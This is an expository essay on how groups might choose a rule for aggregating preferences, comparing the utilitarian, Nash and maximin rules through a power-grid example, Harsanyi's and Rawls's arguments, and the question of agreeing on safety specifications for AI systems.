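# Choosing the rule for aggregating preferences: the veil of ignorance, bargaining over rules, and agreement on AI specifications

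## What it means to choose the rule rather than the outcome

An aggregation rule is a method that takes several parties' preferences or utilities and returns one collective choice. One such rule is to choose the option with the largest total utility, and another is to choose the option under which the worst-off party does best. These rules often give different results, so a group that disagrees about what to do may also disagree about how to decide. Economists and philosophers have studied this second disagreement since the 1950s, mostly in work on the social contract, constitutional choice and bargaining theory. It now also arises in AI safety, where developers, regulators and the people a system affects may have to agree on one formal statement of what the system must and must not do.

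A town chooses an outcome when it votes on whether to build a bridge, and a rule when it decides whether such votes need a simple majority or two thirds. The rule will also apply to questions nobody has thought of yet. Most of welfare economics takes a rule as given and asks which policy ranks highest under it. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, describes the choice of the rule as a "normative meta-decision", which economists have traditionally assigned to an imaginary planner who stands outside society and acts on its behalf. Actual groups have no such planner, only members who must live with the results and can often see which rule would suit them.

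### Options, utilities and three rules

The usual statement of the problem comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains it with a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join, over the tariff the country will charge on EU goods during accession. The feasible options are the tariffs they could agree on, and a party's utility is a number for how much it values each tariff. The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail, in this case the old tariff and no accession. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can bring about disagreement by walking out.

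Write xᵢ for the utility that party i gets from option x, and dᵢ for its utility at the disagreement point. Three rules will recur throughout:

- The utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest sum, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- The Nash rule picks the option with the largest product of gains, (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ), among the options that leave no party below its disagreement utility.
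- The maximin rule picks the option with the largest minimum, min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The Nash rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains, so doubling one party's gain exactly offsets halving another's, whatever the absolute amounts. Bargaining theorists usually apply maximin to gains over the disagreement point and call the result the egalitarian rule. When every party gets 0 from disagreement, each party's gain equals its utility.

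Suppose that parties A, B and C must choose one of four specifications for an AI that will run a power grid. Each party gets 0 if they fail to agree.

| Specification | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 80 | 1 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 108 | 3 |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| Local | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 1 |

Fast is best under the utilitarian rule, Middle under the Nash rule and Even under the maximin rule. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and the parties could not settle which column to use by learning more about the grid. Moving from Fast to Even takes ten units from A and B together and gives three to C, the worst-off party. The rules differ on whether C's gain makes that loss fair.

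If the grid is the only decision these three will ever face, and they can all calculate which specification each rule picks, then A and B will argue for the utilitarian rule and C for maximin. Their disagreement over rules is then mostly the same as their disagreement over specifications. The one difference is that Local, which C likes best by a wide margin, has dropped out because none of the three rules picks it.

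The parties in the example cannot agree to choose a specification by lottery. A lottery with a 75% chance of Fast and a 25% chance of Local would give A, B and C expected utilities of 7.75, 6.25 and 3.75, and all three would prefer it to Middle. A lottery with a 60% chance of Fast and a 40% chance of Local would give them 6.4, 5.2 and 5.4, and all three would prefer it to Even. A group willing to gamble would therefore never adopt Middle or Even outright. However, people may not be willing to take a one-off gamble over how their electricity supply works.

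Most bargaining theory allows such draws, which make the set of feasible utilities convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Without them, some textbook definitions have to be changed. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, point out that the standard egalitarian rule requires exactly equal gains, but a finite menu may contain no option that provides them. The maximin rule defined above selects whichever option has the largest minimum, so it always gives an answer, though sometimes a tie.

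### What happens when one party's utilities change scale

In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, utilities represent which gambles a party would accept. C has a utility of 12 for Local, 3 for Middle and 0 for no agreement. Because 3 is a quarter of 12, C is indifferent between getting Middle for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of Local with no agreement otherwise. This gamble is only a way to measure C's preferences and need not be an available option. If all of C's utilities are multiplied by ten, Local is worth 120 and Middle 30, which is still a quarter as much. C would accept exactly the same gambles as before, so the new numbers describe the same preferences.

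| Specification | A | B | C × 10 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 800 | 8 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 30 | 42 | 1,080 | 6 |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 40 | 48 | 640 | 4 |
| Local | 1 | 1 | 120 | 122 | 120 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule now picks Local. The maximin rule now picks Fast, the specification that gave C least, because C is no longer the worst-off party under Fast on the new numbers. The Nash rule still picks Middle because every product is ten times larger, which leaves their order unchanged.

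Two of the three rules, then, give no definite answer until someone has decided how C's units compare with everyone else's. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) separates two kinds of comparison this might involve. The utilitarian rule needs comparisons of differences, such as whether C gains more than A loses when the group moves from Fast to Local. The maximin rule needs comparisons of levels, such as whether C under Fast is worse off than A under Local. If we instead add 6 to each of C's utilities, including C's utility from disagreement, every sum rises by 6 and the utilitarian choice stays at Fast. The minima become 7, 6, 4 and 1, so maximin switches from Even to Fast. (Applied to gains, maximin would stay at Even, but it would then rest on a comparison of one party's gains with another's.) Neither this change nor the earlier one affects the Nash rule's choice. The Nash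 rule needs neither kind of comparison, which is a large part of its appeal to people who doubt that such comparisons are possible.

That indifference can also look like a fault. Xu and Yoshihara distinguish two things that multiplying a utility function might represent. It might be a change of units, like restating a distance in feet instead of yards, which a rule should ignore. Or it might be a change in intensity, so that C has ten times as much at stake, perhaps because C's district depends on electric heating and A's does not. The Nash rule gives the same answer in both cases. Someone who thinks C's greater need should count will want a rule that responds to it, and will have to supply the comparison between people that such a rule requires.

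The Nash rule also depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose, with the original numbers, that C owns some generators and would get 2.5 rather than 0 if the talks failed. Fast would now leave C worse off than no agreement. The product of gains is 6 × 6 × 0.5 = 18 for Middle, 4 × 4 × 1.5 = 24 for Even and 9.5 for Local, so the Nash rule switches to Even. C does better because it has less to lose if the talks fail, although the specifications are the same. This is appropriate in a theory that predicts how bargaining turns out, but questionable in a standard of fairness, because the parties' existing advantages carry straight through to the result.

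### Axioms

Arguing from examples has limits, because anyone can find a case where a rival's rule gives a bad result. The alternative is to argue from axioms, which are general properties that a rule should have on every problem. This literature relies mostly on five of them.

| Axiom | What it requires | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | Never pick an option if another is better for someone and worse for no one | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps a weaker form |
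| Symmetry | Treat the parties alike when the problem looks the same from every side | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Scale invariance | Ignore a change in the units or zero point of one party's utility | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same choice when options that lost drop off the menu | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Monotonicity | Never make a party worse off because new options have appeared | Breaks | Breaks | Depends on the menu |

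The weaker form of Pareto efficiency rules out an option only when another is better for everyone. Suppose a fifth specification offered the grid parties (4, 4, 9). Its minimum is 4, the same as Even's, so maximin ranks the two equally, even though C would gain five units under the fifth and no one would lose. The usual fix is to break such ties by comparing the next-worst-off party, and so on upwards.

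A symmetric rule, which ignores the parties' names, can leave a group without a decision. If two parties face a menu of (2, 1) and (1, 2), the rule has to return both options, and something else must break the tie. The Nash rule is prone to such ties when lotteries are unavailable. In Xu and Yoshihara's example, the menu is (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), and all three products are 36, so the Nash rule does not favor the equal split.

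All three rules satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives because the score each gives an option does not depend on which other options are available. If a losing option is removed, the winner still has the highest score. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the two-party version of minimax relative concession, violates the axiom because it measures each party's gain against the largest gain available to that party, and removing an option can change that maximum.

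The Nash, utilitarian and maximin rules all violate monotonicity on the grid menu, because adding an option can leave some parties worse off. Adding Middle switches the Nash rule's choice from Fast to Middle, so A loses four units and B loses two. Adding Fast makes C worse off under the utilitarian rule, and adding Even makes A and B worse off under maximin, which would otherwise pick Middle. Yet Kıbrıs lists the egalitarian rule as satisfying even a very strong form of monotonicity. That result depends on free disposal, the assumption that the parties can always agree to throw utility away. With free disposal and no Even, the egalitarian rule would pick Middle and discard three units each from A and B, leaving everyone with 3. Adding Even would then raise everyone to 4. On the grid menu, nobody can discard utility and no specification is better for all parties than another, so any rule that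 ever switches to a newly added specification makes someone worse off.

Nash's own case for his rule was a theorem. When lotteries are available, his is the only rule that satisfies Pareto efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. With two parties the proof is short:

1. By scale invariance, choose units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the option with the largest product is (1, 1).
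2. No feasible point can have a sum above 2. If one did, a lottery that leaned slightly towards it from (1, 1) would have a larger product.
3. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set of points whose sums are at most 2. On that larger set, symmetry and Pareto efficiency force the choice of (1, 1).
4. Take away the points that were never really feasible. Since (1, 1) survives, independence requires the rule to go on choosing it.

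*Mechanism Design view to the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2011) states the theorem for any number of parties. The grid example shows why the lotteries matter. If we choose units that put Middle at (1, 1, 1), then Local is at (1/6, 1/6, 4). Those numbers sum to about 4.33, well above the 3 that the second step would allow.

A different list of axioms leads to a different rule. In 1977 the economist Ehud Kalai proved that only the egalitarian rule satisfies all of weak Pareto efficiency, symmetry, strong monotonicity and independence from the zero point of each party's utility. Choosing a rule by its axioms still requires a value judgment, but the axioms make that judgment visible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of methods for combining human feedback on AI systems, describes the use of axioms in the same way.

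### Why a proof of safety leaves the question open

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of AI designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a power grid, one of the applications the paper names, the specification might require that no district face more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of losing power for a day. The guarantee depends on the quality of the model and the specification, and it does not cover how the specification was chosen. A verifier could produce a sound proof for a controller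 that implements Fast and another for one that implements Local, but C would still object to the first controller and A to the second. The paper says that the risk criteria in a specification should "ideally be determined by collective deliberation", but the rule for aggregating preferences in that deliberation would still have to be chosen.

Dalrymple makes a more definite proposal in *A list of core AI safety problems*. He would accept differing models and specifications from all stakeholders, meaning everyone whose preferences are to count, and search for a Nash bargaining solution among them. The disagreement point would be the result of letting one randomly chosen stakeholder decide alone. This fully specifies a rule, but it raises the question of why stakeholders who would do better under maximin, or with another disagreement point, should accept it. The British research agency ARIA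 now funds a project on "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", according to the acknowledgments of *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026).

Other work on AI faces the same difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but adds that institutions such as voting manage it in ways people accept. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that equal weighting, consensus and max-min welfare express different normative priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the aggregation rule may itself need participatory or institutional justification. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), want questions such as how much weight each group of stakeholders gets to be decided democratically too,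 for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers.

But a council also needs a rule for reaching its decisions, and its members may disagree about which rule to use. Settling that disagreement requires another rule, and so on, with no obvious stopping point. The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that there was one. He wrote in 1973, in a passage Manski quotes, that "there cannot be any rule that is completely acceptable to all."

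Attempts to prove him wrong, or to come close, fall into four kinds. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would turn out to be. Harsanyi concluded that they would choose the utilitarian rule, and Rawls that they would choose maximin. The philosopher David Gauthier let the parties keep their knowledge and asked what rational bargainers would concede to one another. Game theorists have studied negotiation over the rule itself, in which each party proposes a bargaining rule and a mechanism turns the proposals into an outcome. The fourth approach, constitutional agreement under uncertainty, relies on a less artificial kind of ignorance. People who cannot foresee which decisions a rule will govern, or which side of those decisions they will be on, may accept the rule while disagreeing about much of what it will later decide.

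## Harsanyi's view: equal chances lead to average utility

The economist John Harsanyi treated the moral question as one about risk. In his view, someone who wants to compare two social arrangements impartially should ask which one they would rather live in if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Economists already had a theory of rational choice under risk, and Harsanyi argued that it implies the utilitarian rule.

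Another economist, William Vickrey, had the idea first. One paragraph of his 1945 paper describes a person choosing which version of an economy to join, with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it". Harsanyi (1953) made the argument independently in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, in two pages without symbols. His argument went against prevailing opinion. Since the 1930s, many economists had treated a utility function as only a record of the order of someone's preferences. Even after von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown how to derive more than an order from choices between gambles, most commentators thought this had little or no relevance to welfare economics, according to Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008).

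Vickrey's chooser keeps their own tastes and is uncertain only about their income. In Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the observer must imagine taking on each person's "subjective attitudes and tastes" along with their circumstances. In the grid example, an observer who barely notices power cuts must imagine being C, who heats the house with electricity and dreads losing it in January, rather than imagine themselves in C's house. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, argues that without this step the observer has not set aside enough of their own perspective to make a moral judgment. Vickrey's version also reaches the utilitarian formula only by assuming that everyone has the same preferences about risk.

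### The argument step by step

Harsanyi set the argument out formally in a book of 1977, but it relied on one more assumption than the book made clear. Mongin's reconstruction supplies it. The basic notion is an extended preference, a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. An observer with extended preferences can decide, for instance, whether it would be worse to be C under Fast or A under Local. There are four assumptions:

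1. Von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality. The observer's extended preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, independence, will matter later: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not change which is better. The axioms guarantee a function v, which gives a number v(x, j) to being person j in situation x, such that the observer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of v.
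2. Equal chance. The observer judges x morally better than y exactly when they would prefer an equal chance of being each person in x to an equal chance of being each person in y.
3. Consideration of others. When the observer imagines being j in both situations, they prefer x to y exactly when j does.
4. Uniform extended preferences. Every observer has the same extended preferences.

The average now follows in a few lines. With n people, an equal chance of being anyone in x is a gamble with n possible results, each of probability 1/n. By the first assumption its value is

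v(x, 1)/n + v(x, 2)/n + … + v(x, n)/n.

By the third, v(x, j) ranks situations in the same order as person j, so it can serve as a utility function for j. Call it uⱼ(x). By the second, the moral ranking is simply the ranking of these gambles, so the moral value of x is

W(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)] / n.

The fourth assumption ensures that all observers arrive at the same W. Without it, each observer may arrive at a different average. The dispute over whether extended preferences would coincide is about how to compare one person's utility with another's.

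For the three grid parties, the averages are 19/3 (about 6.33) for Fast, 5 for Middle, 4 for Even and about 4.67 for Local, so the observer picks Fast.

The utilities already allow for caution, because they reflect which gambles people would accept. Choosing Fast over Even is therefore less reckless than it can look, even though the observer gives up a certain 4 and accepts a one-in-three chance of ending up as C with 1. Suppose two people each have utility equal to the square root of their income. An income of 100 for one and 0 for the other gives an average utility of 5, and so does an income of 25 each. An observer who maximizes average utility would therefore accept losing up to half of all income to eliminate that inequality. The utilitarian rule ignores how a given total of utility is distributed, but its ranking of options can depend heavily on how money or electricity is distributed.

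The calculation for the grid also assumes that the figures in the table are the observer's own. A and C both get 4 under Even, so the observer must be indifferent between being A and being C under that rule. An observer who thought that C had ten times as much at stake would choose Local instead. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, make the same point with an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, get fruit. Ann's own scale might run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, but the observer must still decide how good it is to be Ann with a banana compared with being Bob with one. The weight of each person's utility in the average therefore depends on where the observer places the ends of that person's scale, even though the chances are assumed to be equal.

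Mongin also doubts the second assumption, that the chances are equal. If it is a demand for equal treatment, it puts equal weights into the formula from the start, so the argument proves less than it seemed to. If it is a claim about what a person in complete ignorance should believe, it is open to dispute. Mongin works out a version in which observers use their own probabilities of being each person. The result is still a sum, but with unequal weights that can differ between observers.

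### Reaching a sum without the veil

Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains a second argument in which nobody has to imagine being anyone else. Economists call its result the aggregation theorem. Suppose that each individual's preferences over lotteries obey expected utility theory, that society's preferences over the same lotteries obey it too, and that society goes along with unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

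W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

These are modest-looking premises for such a definite conclusion, and it is worth seeing where the addition comes from. In the example that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. Compare two ways of using a coin. In the first, heads means that both get their fruit and tails that neither does. In the second, heads means that only Ann gets hers and tails that only Bob does. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so neither of them minds which lottery they face. Society must then be indifferent as well. Since society also obeys expected utility theory,

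½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(only Ann) + ½W(only Bob).

If we set W(neither) to 0 and double both sides, W(both) equals W(only Ann) plus W(only Bob). When a choice affects only Ann, society must be indifferent between any two lotteries that she is indifferent between. Since she and society both obey expected utility theory, W(only Ann) must then be a constant times her utility, with her utility from no fruit set to 0. The same is true for Bob, and the constants are the weights.

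Someone who values equality for its own sake should object to the comparison of the two coins. The first lottery always leaves Ann and Bob equal and the second never does, which could be a reason to prefer the first even though neither of them has a preference. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, mentions this as a principled ground for rejecting the unanimity condition for prospects, though not for final results. Rejecting it means overruling people about a lottery on which they all agree.

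The theorem does not fully determine the weights. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain that in the 1955 version, the weights need not be positive or unique. Positive weights require that society also prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one. Unique ratios between the weights require that, for each person, there be a pair of lotteries between which that person has a preference and everybody else is indifferent. Even then, the weights depend on the choice of units. If Bob's utilities are all halved, his weight must double to produce the same social ranking.

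The choice of weights can change the result in the grid example. With equal weights, Fast beats Local 19 to 14. If C's weight rises to 1.5 while A and B keep a weight of 1, Local beats Fast 20 to 19.5. The theorem does not determine which of these weights is right.

It does rule out Middle and Even, though. All three parties prefer the 75–25 lottery between Fast and Local to Middle, so the lottery has a higher weighted sum than Middle for any positive weights. The lottery's sum is an average of the sums for Fast and Local, so at least one of those two must have a higher sum than Middle. The same reasoning with a 60–40 lottery rules out Even. A group that accepts Harsanyi's premises can therefore discard the Nash rule's choice and the maximin rule's choice before it has settled any comparisons between persons. The group needs to have preferences about these lotteries, but nobody has to hold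 one.

If the parties can say who is better off than whom, they could settle the weights with a principle of impartiality that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of well-being. Together with the theorem, it requires everyone to have the same utility function, and so the same weight. Harsanyi wrote in 1955 that a rational and impartial person must "act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility". For example, anyone who chooses Fast over Local acts as though C's units count for less than about 1.45 times as much as those of A and B, even if they think such comparisons make no sense.

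The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, a limit that would matter to real stakeholders. Mongin reports that it does not extend to people with different beliefs, even under weak versions of the unanimity condition. A might favor a specification because A expects mild winters, while C might favor the same one because C expects severe winters and thinks the specification copes well with them. They favor the same specification because of conflicting expectations, one of which is wrong, so it is hard to see why society should have to defer to their agreement.

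### Diamond's objection: fair lotteries

Both theorems require the social or moral ranking itself to obey expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. Suppose A and B both want the only spare generator, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Their average utility is ½ whether it goes to A, goes to B, or is assigned by a coin toss. Harsanyi's observer must be indifferent among the three, because the independence axiom does not allow a mixture of two equally good options to be better than either. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives B what he called a "fair shake".

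Most people who have drawn straws will find this objection persuasive, but Harsanyi rejected it. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, defends the axioms as "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions", and in the title of a 1975 reply to his critics he asks whether welfare economists have a special exemption from them. He also argued that the lottery of birth had already given everyone an equal chance of every place in society, so a further toss was unnecessary. This second answer is weak because B knows who B is, and is unlikely to accept an imaginary draw before birth as a substitute for a real one now.

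The appeal to rationality is stronger than it first looks. A planner who strictly prefers tossing the coin to simply giving A the generator should, if their preferences stay the same, want to toss again whenever A wins. Diamond's supporters will answer that there is no reason to toss again because B has already had a chance. But then they are treating "A gets it after a fair toss" and "A gets it by decree" as different outcomes, and the axioms no longer require indifference between the toss and the decree. If being passed over without a chance lowers a district's utility by 0.1, average utility is 0.45 when A is given the generator directly and 0.5 with the coin toss, so the utilitarian rule favors the toss.

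*Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023) finds this reply partly right, but asks whether anyone can redescribe the outcomes to fit Diamond's judgment without contradiction. Even if someone can, always allowing redescription when an axiom gives an unwelcome answer would mean that the axioms no longer exclude anything, and the derivation of the sum would become much less convincing. Harsanyi's best position is probably that fairness counts only through people's utilities, when they mind being treated unfairly. This commits him to saying that a secretly rigged draw is no worse than an honest one if the loser never finds out and would not have minded.

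As a fallback that involves no lotteries, Harsanyi's 1955 paper also endorses a result by the economist Marcus Fleming. The result assumes separability, meaning that if two outcomes differ only for two people, which outcome is better does not depend on how everyone else is doing. With at least three people and some technical conditions, this again produces a sum. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi held that a critic would have to defeat all three of his arguments. But this third argument proves less than he needed. It shows only that moral value is the sum of some function of each person's situation. The Nash rule also fits that description, since maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms.

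### The Sen–Weymark objection: whether these utilities measure welfare

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but questioned whether the utilities in it measure welfare. Both theorems add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how people choose between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. John Weymark later formalized the objection. If one set of numbers represents the order of a person's preferences, so do the cubes of those numbers, and nothing in expected utility theory shows that the first set measures welfare and the second does not. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that if welfare were the cube of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, Harsanyi's social ranking would be based on the sum of the cube roots of welfare. The ranking itself would not change, but it would no longer count as utilitarian.

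So far, the numbers in the grid example have been gambling utilities. Suppose instead that they measure welfare, and that all three parties are cautious, so that their gambling utility is the logarithm of their welfare. A would now turn down the 75–25 lottery and keep Middle. Adding logarithms ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the original numbers, so Harsanyi's observer chooses Middle, as the Nash rule did. If the parties are more cautious still, with a gambling utility of minus one over the fourth power of welfare, the observer chooses Even. Harsanyi's argument is therefore compatible with any of the three results that the rules originally gave, depending on how people's attitudes to risk relate to their welfare.

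Harsanyi never accepted that there was a problem. He replied that if Sen agreed that rational policy maximizes a sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right to be unmoved by it. She argues that before the 1940s the word "well-being" had no definite scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. Likewise, people may know which of two lives is better without there being any fact about how much better. On this view, Harsanyi picked one precise meaning and proved something about it, as physicists did when they learned from relativity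 that "mass" had covered two different quantities.

Her conclusion is tentative, and she fully accepts a related criticism, that the theorems support at most a weighted sum. The main challenge to her view comes from rival scales for measuring welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several. One counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. Another is based on how many years in one state of health are worth a single year in a better one. Each requires an awkward assumption, such as that a year is worth the same however many others a person has had. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2022) argues that natural hypotheses about welfare lead to a measure that uses the same kind of evidence about preferences as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility but differs from it, and that this changes the analysis of social welfare. If such a measure is at least as natural as Harsanyi's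 scale, his choice of what to mean by "welfare" seems to need more justification.

Greaves's defense clears Harsanyi of confusing two things, but it is less help to a group that has to pick a rule, because the ranking of the four specifications is the same whatever the numbers are called. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk draw out a more important result, which holds however the dispute over terms is settled. Harsanyi's premises, together with impartiality, tie a group's attitude to inequality to its members' attitude to risk. If it is reasonable for a person to gamble with their own welfare at fair odds, the group should maximize total welfare, but if it is reasonable to be cautious, the group should give the worse-off exactly as much extra weight as that caution implies.

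The most obvious objection is to the step from one person to many. Someone who takes a gamble and loses at least had a chance of winning. Under Fast, A and B gain and C loses, but C never had a chance of being A or B.

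## Rawls's view: without probabilities, protect the worst-off

Rawls opposed the utilitarian rule, but not because C never had a chance of being A or B. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) considers a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness, and that he would have accepted the principle of maximizing average happiness even at the risk of becoming a slave himself. The slaves might answer that nobody ever took such a gamble. Rawls thinks this answer would be a mistake, because his own theory also relies on an agreement that nobody ever made. He thinks they should answer instead that people choosing under fair conditions would have rejected the slaveholder's principle.

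### What the parties know and what they choose

Rawls calls this imagined choice the original position and the limits on the parties' knowledge the veil of ignorance. The parties do not know their class, talents, idea of a good life or attitude to risk, how rich their society is, or which generation they belong to. They do know the general facts of economics and psychology, and that resources are scarce enough for people to make conflicting claims on them. The only thing Harsanyi's observer does not know is which person they will be, whereas Rawls's parties could not see the table of utilities for the power grid.

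The parties behind the veil choose principles for what Rawls calls the basic structure, meaning the main political, legal and economic institutions, which shape people's prospects over their whole lives. The principles must be public and final, and they may not mention anyone by name. They must also settle conflicting claims without relying on bargaining power. Rawls illustrates this last requirement with an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Matthew has less to fear from a failure to agree, so Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. If Matthew did not care whether Luke was playing, the same method would let Matthew play whenever he liked. Rawls takes this as a sign that something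 has gone wrong, and he cites Sen for a similar criticism of the Nash rule.

The parties judge how well off people are by their primary goods, the things people want whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls avoids utility partly because the methods for comparing it between people have moral consequences of their own. One method gives everyone's worst situation a utility of 0 and everyone's best a utility of 1. This generally gives people with simple desires the stronger claims, even though it looks impartial, because they need fewer resources to get close to 1.

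Rawls argues that the parties would agree on two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and, under what Rawls calls the difference principle, allows only those social and economic inequalities that do the most for the least advantaged group. The liberties have priority, so once a society can secure them, it may not trade any of them for economic gains.

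Suppose a society can have one of four economies, and utility rises in proportion to income, so the same numbers can represent both income and utility.

| Economy | Better-off half | Worse-off half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Incentives | 16 | 13 | 14.5 |
| Growth | 30 | 11 | 20.5 |
| Bonded | 50 | 2 | 26 |

The average principle selects Bonded, under which the worse-off half may not leave their employers. Rawls's basic liberties rule out Bonded however much it produces, and the difference principle then selects Incentives from the other three options.

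### When maximin reasoning is sensible

Decision theorists also use the word "maximin" for a rule about individual choice under uncertainty: take the option whose worst possible result is best. Rawls illustrates it with three possible decisions. The first could lose $700 or gain $800 or $1,200. The second could lose $800 or gain $700 or $1,400. The third could lose $500 or gain $600 or $800. Under maximin, the third is best because its possible loss is the smallest. If every result were equally likely, the third would gain $300 on average and the others about $433 each. Giving up about $133 on average makes sense if losing $700 would mean ruin, but not if it would only be annoying.

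Rawls agrees that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He thinks it becomes sensible under three conditions, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate how likely the various results are.
2. The chooser cares very little about gaining more than maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to results that the chooser could hardly accept.

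He argues that the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree. The parties have no evidence about what kind of society they live in. Whether they should then treat all positions as equally likely is a separate dispute. The two principles guarantee them secure liberties and a reasonable standard of living, so they have little reason to gamble for more. The average principle might justify taking away a minority's freedom if the majority would gain more than the minority lost.

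By 2001 Rawls had come to rely mainly on the second and third conditions, and gave the absence of probabilities only a minor role. Freedom of religion shows why. A party does not know whether the person they represent belongs to the majority faith or a small sect. Even if they knew the rough odds, they would not understand what a religious conviction is if they risked that person's freedom to worship for a higher income.

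A utilitarian can accept all of this. If utility falls steeply when people lose their basic liberties and rises only slowly once they have them, someone who maximizes expected utility will be just as cautious. Rawls replied that any conception of justice can be written as maximizing some "doctored" function, and that the utilitarian's function here would represent the needs of free and equal citizens rather than anyone's actual preferences. His reply seems right, but it means that the caution comes from an assumption about what people most need, and the special rule for uncertainty adds little.

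The argument also supports the liberties much better than it supports the difference principle. Someone in the worse-off half under Growth has all their rights and an income of 11, which is more than they would have had under equality. That is hardly a result they must avoid no matter what. Rawls came to agree that the maximin conditions give the difference principle little support. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already called maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and set out to defend the standard of equity without using the rule for uncertain choices.

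### Arguments that do not depend on maximin

One of these arguments starts from the difference between choosing and agreeing. A person who makes an agreement in good faith must expect to keep it even in the worst case, whereas a person who takes a gamble can plan to escape the consequences if it goes badly. The parties in the original position are agreeing permanently, so Rawls argues that they must consider what he calls the strains of commitment. They cannot honestly promise to accept a lifelong loss of freedom so that others may have more, because they have no reason to think they could keep the promise.

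One could fairly object that the difference principle strains people too, since the better-off half gets 16 under Incentives and could have had 30. Rawls answers that the utilitarian rule demands more. It asks people who already have less to accept still lower prospects for the benefit of people who have more, which he considers an extreme demand to make of anyone over a whole life. The difference principle, he argues, asks the better-off to give up only a further advantage.

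Rawls also argues that because everyone in the society will know which principle governs it, the parties have to consider the effects of that knowledge. Under a public utilitarian rule, the least advantaged know that their prospects are lower so that others can gain, and Rawls expects this to damage their self-respect. A utilitarian might reply that the calculation already includes this damage, and that if people are happier believing in Rawls's principles, society should teach them those principles. But then the parties would have chosen Rawls's principles as the public standard, which is all he set out to show.

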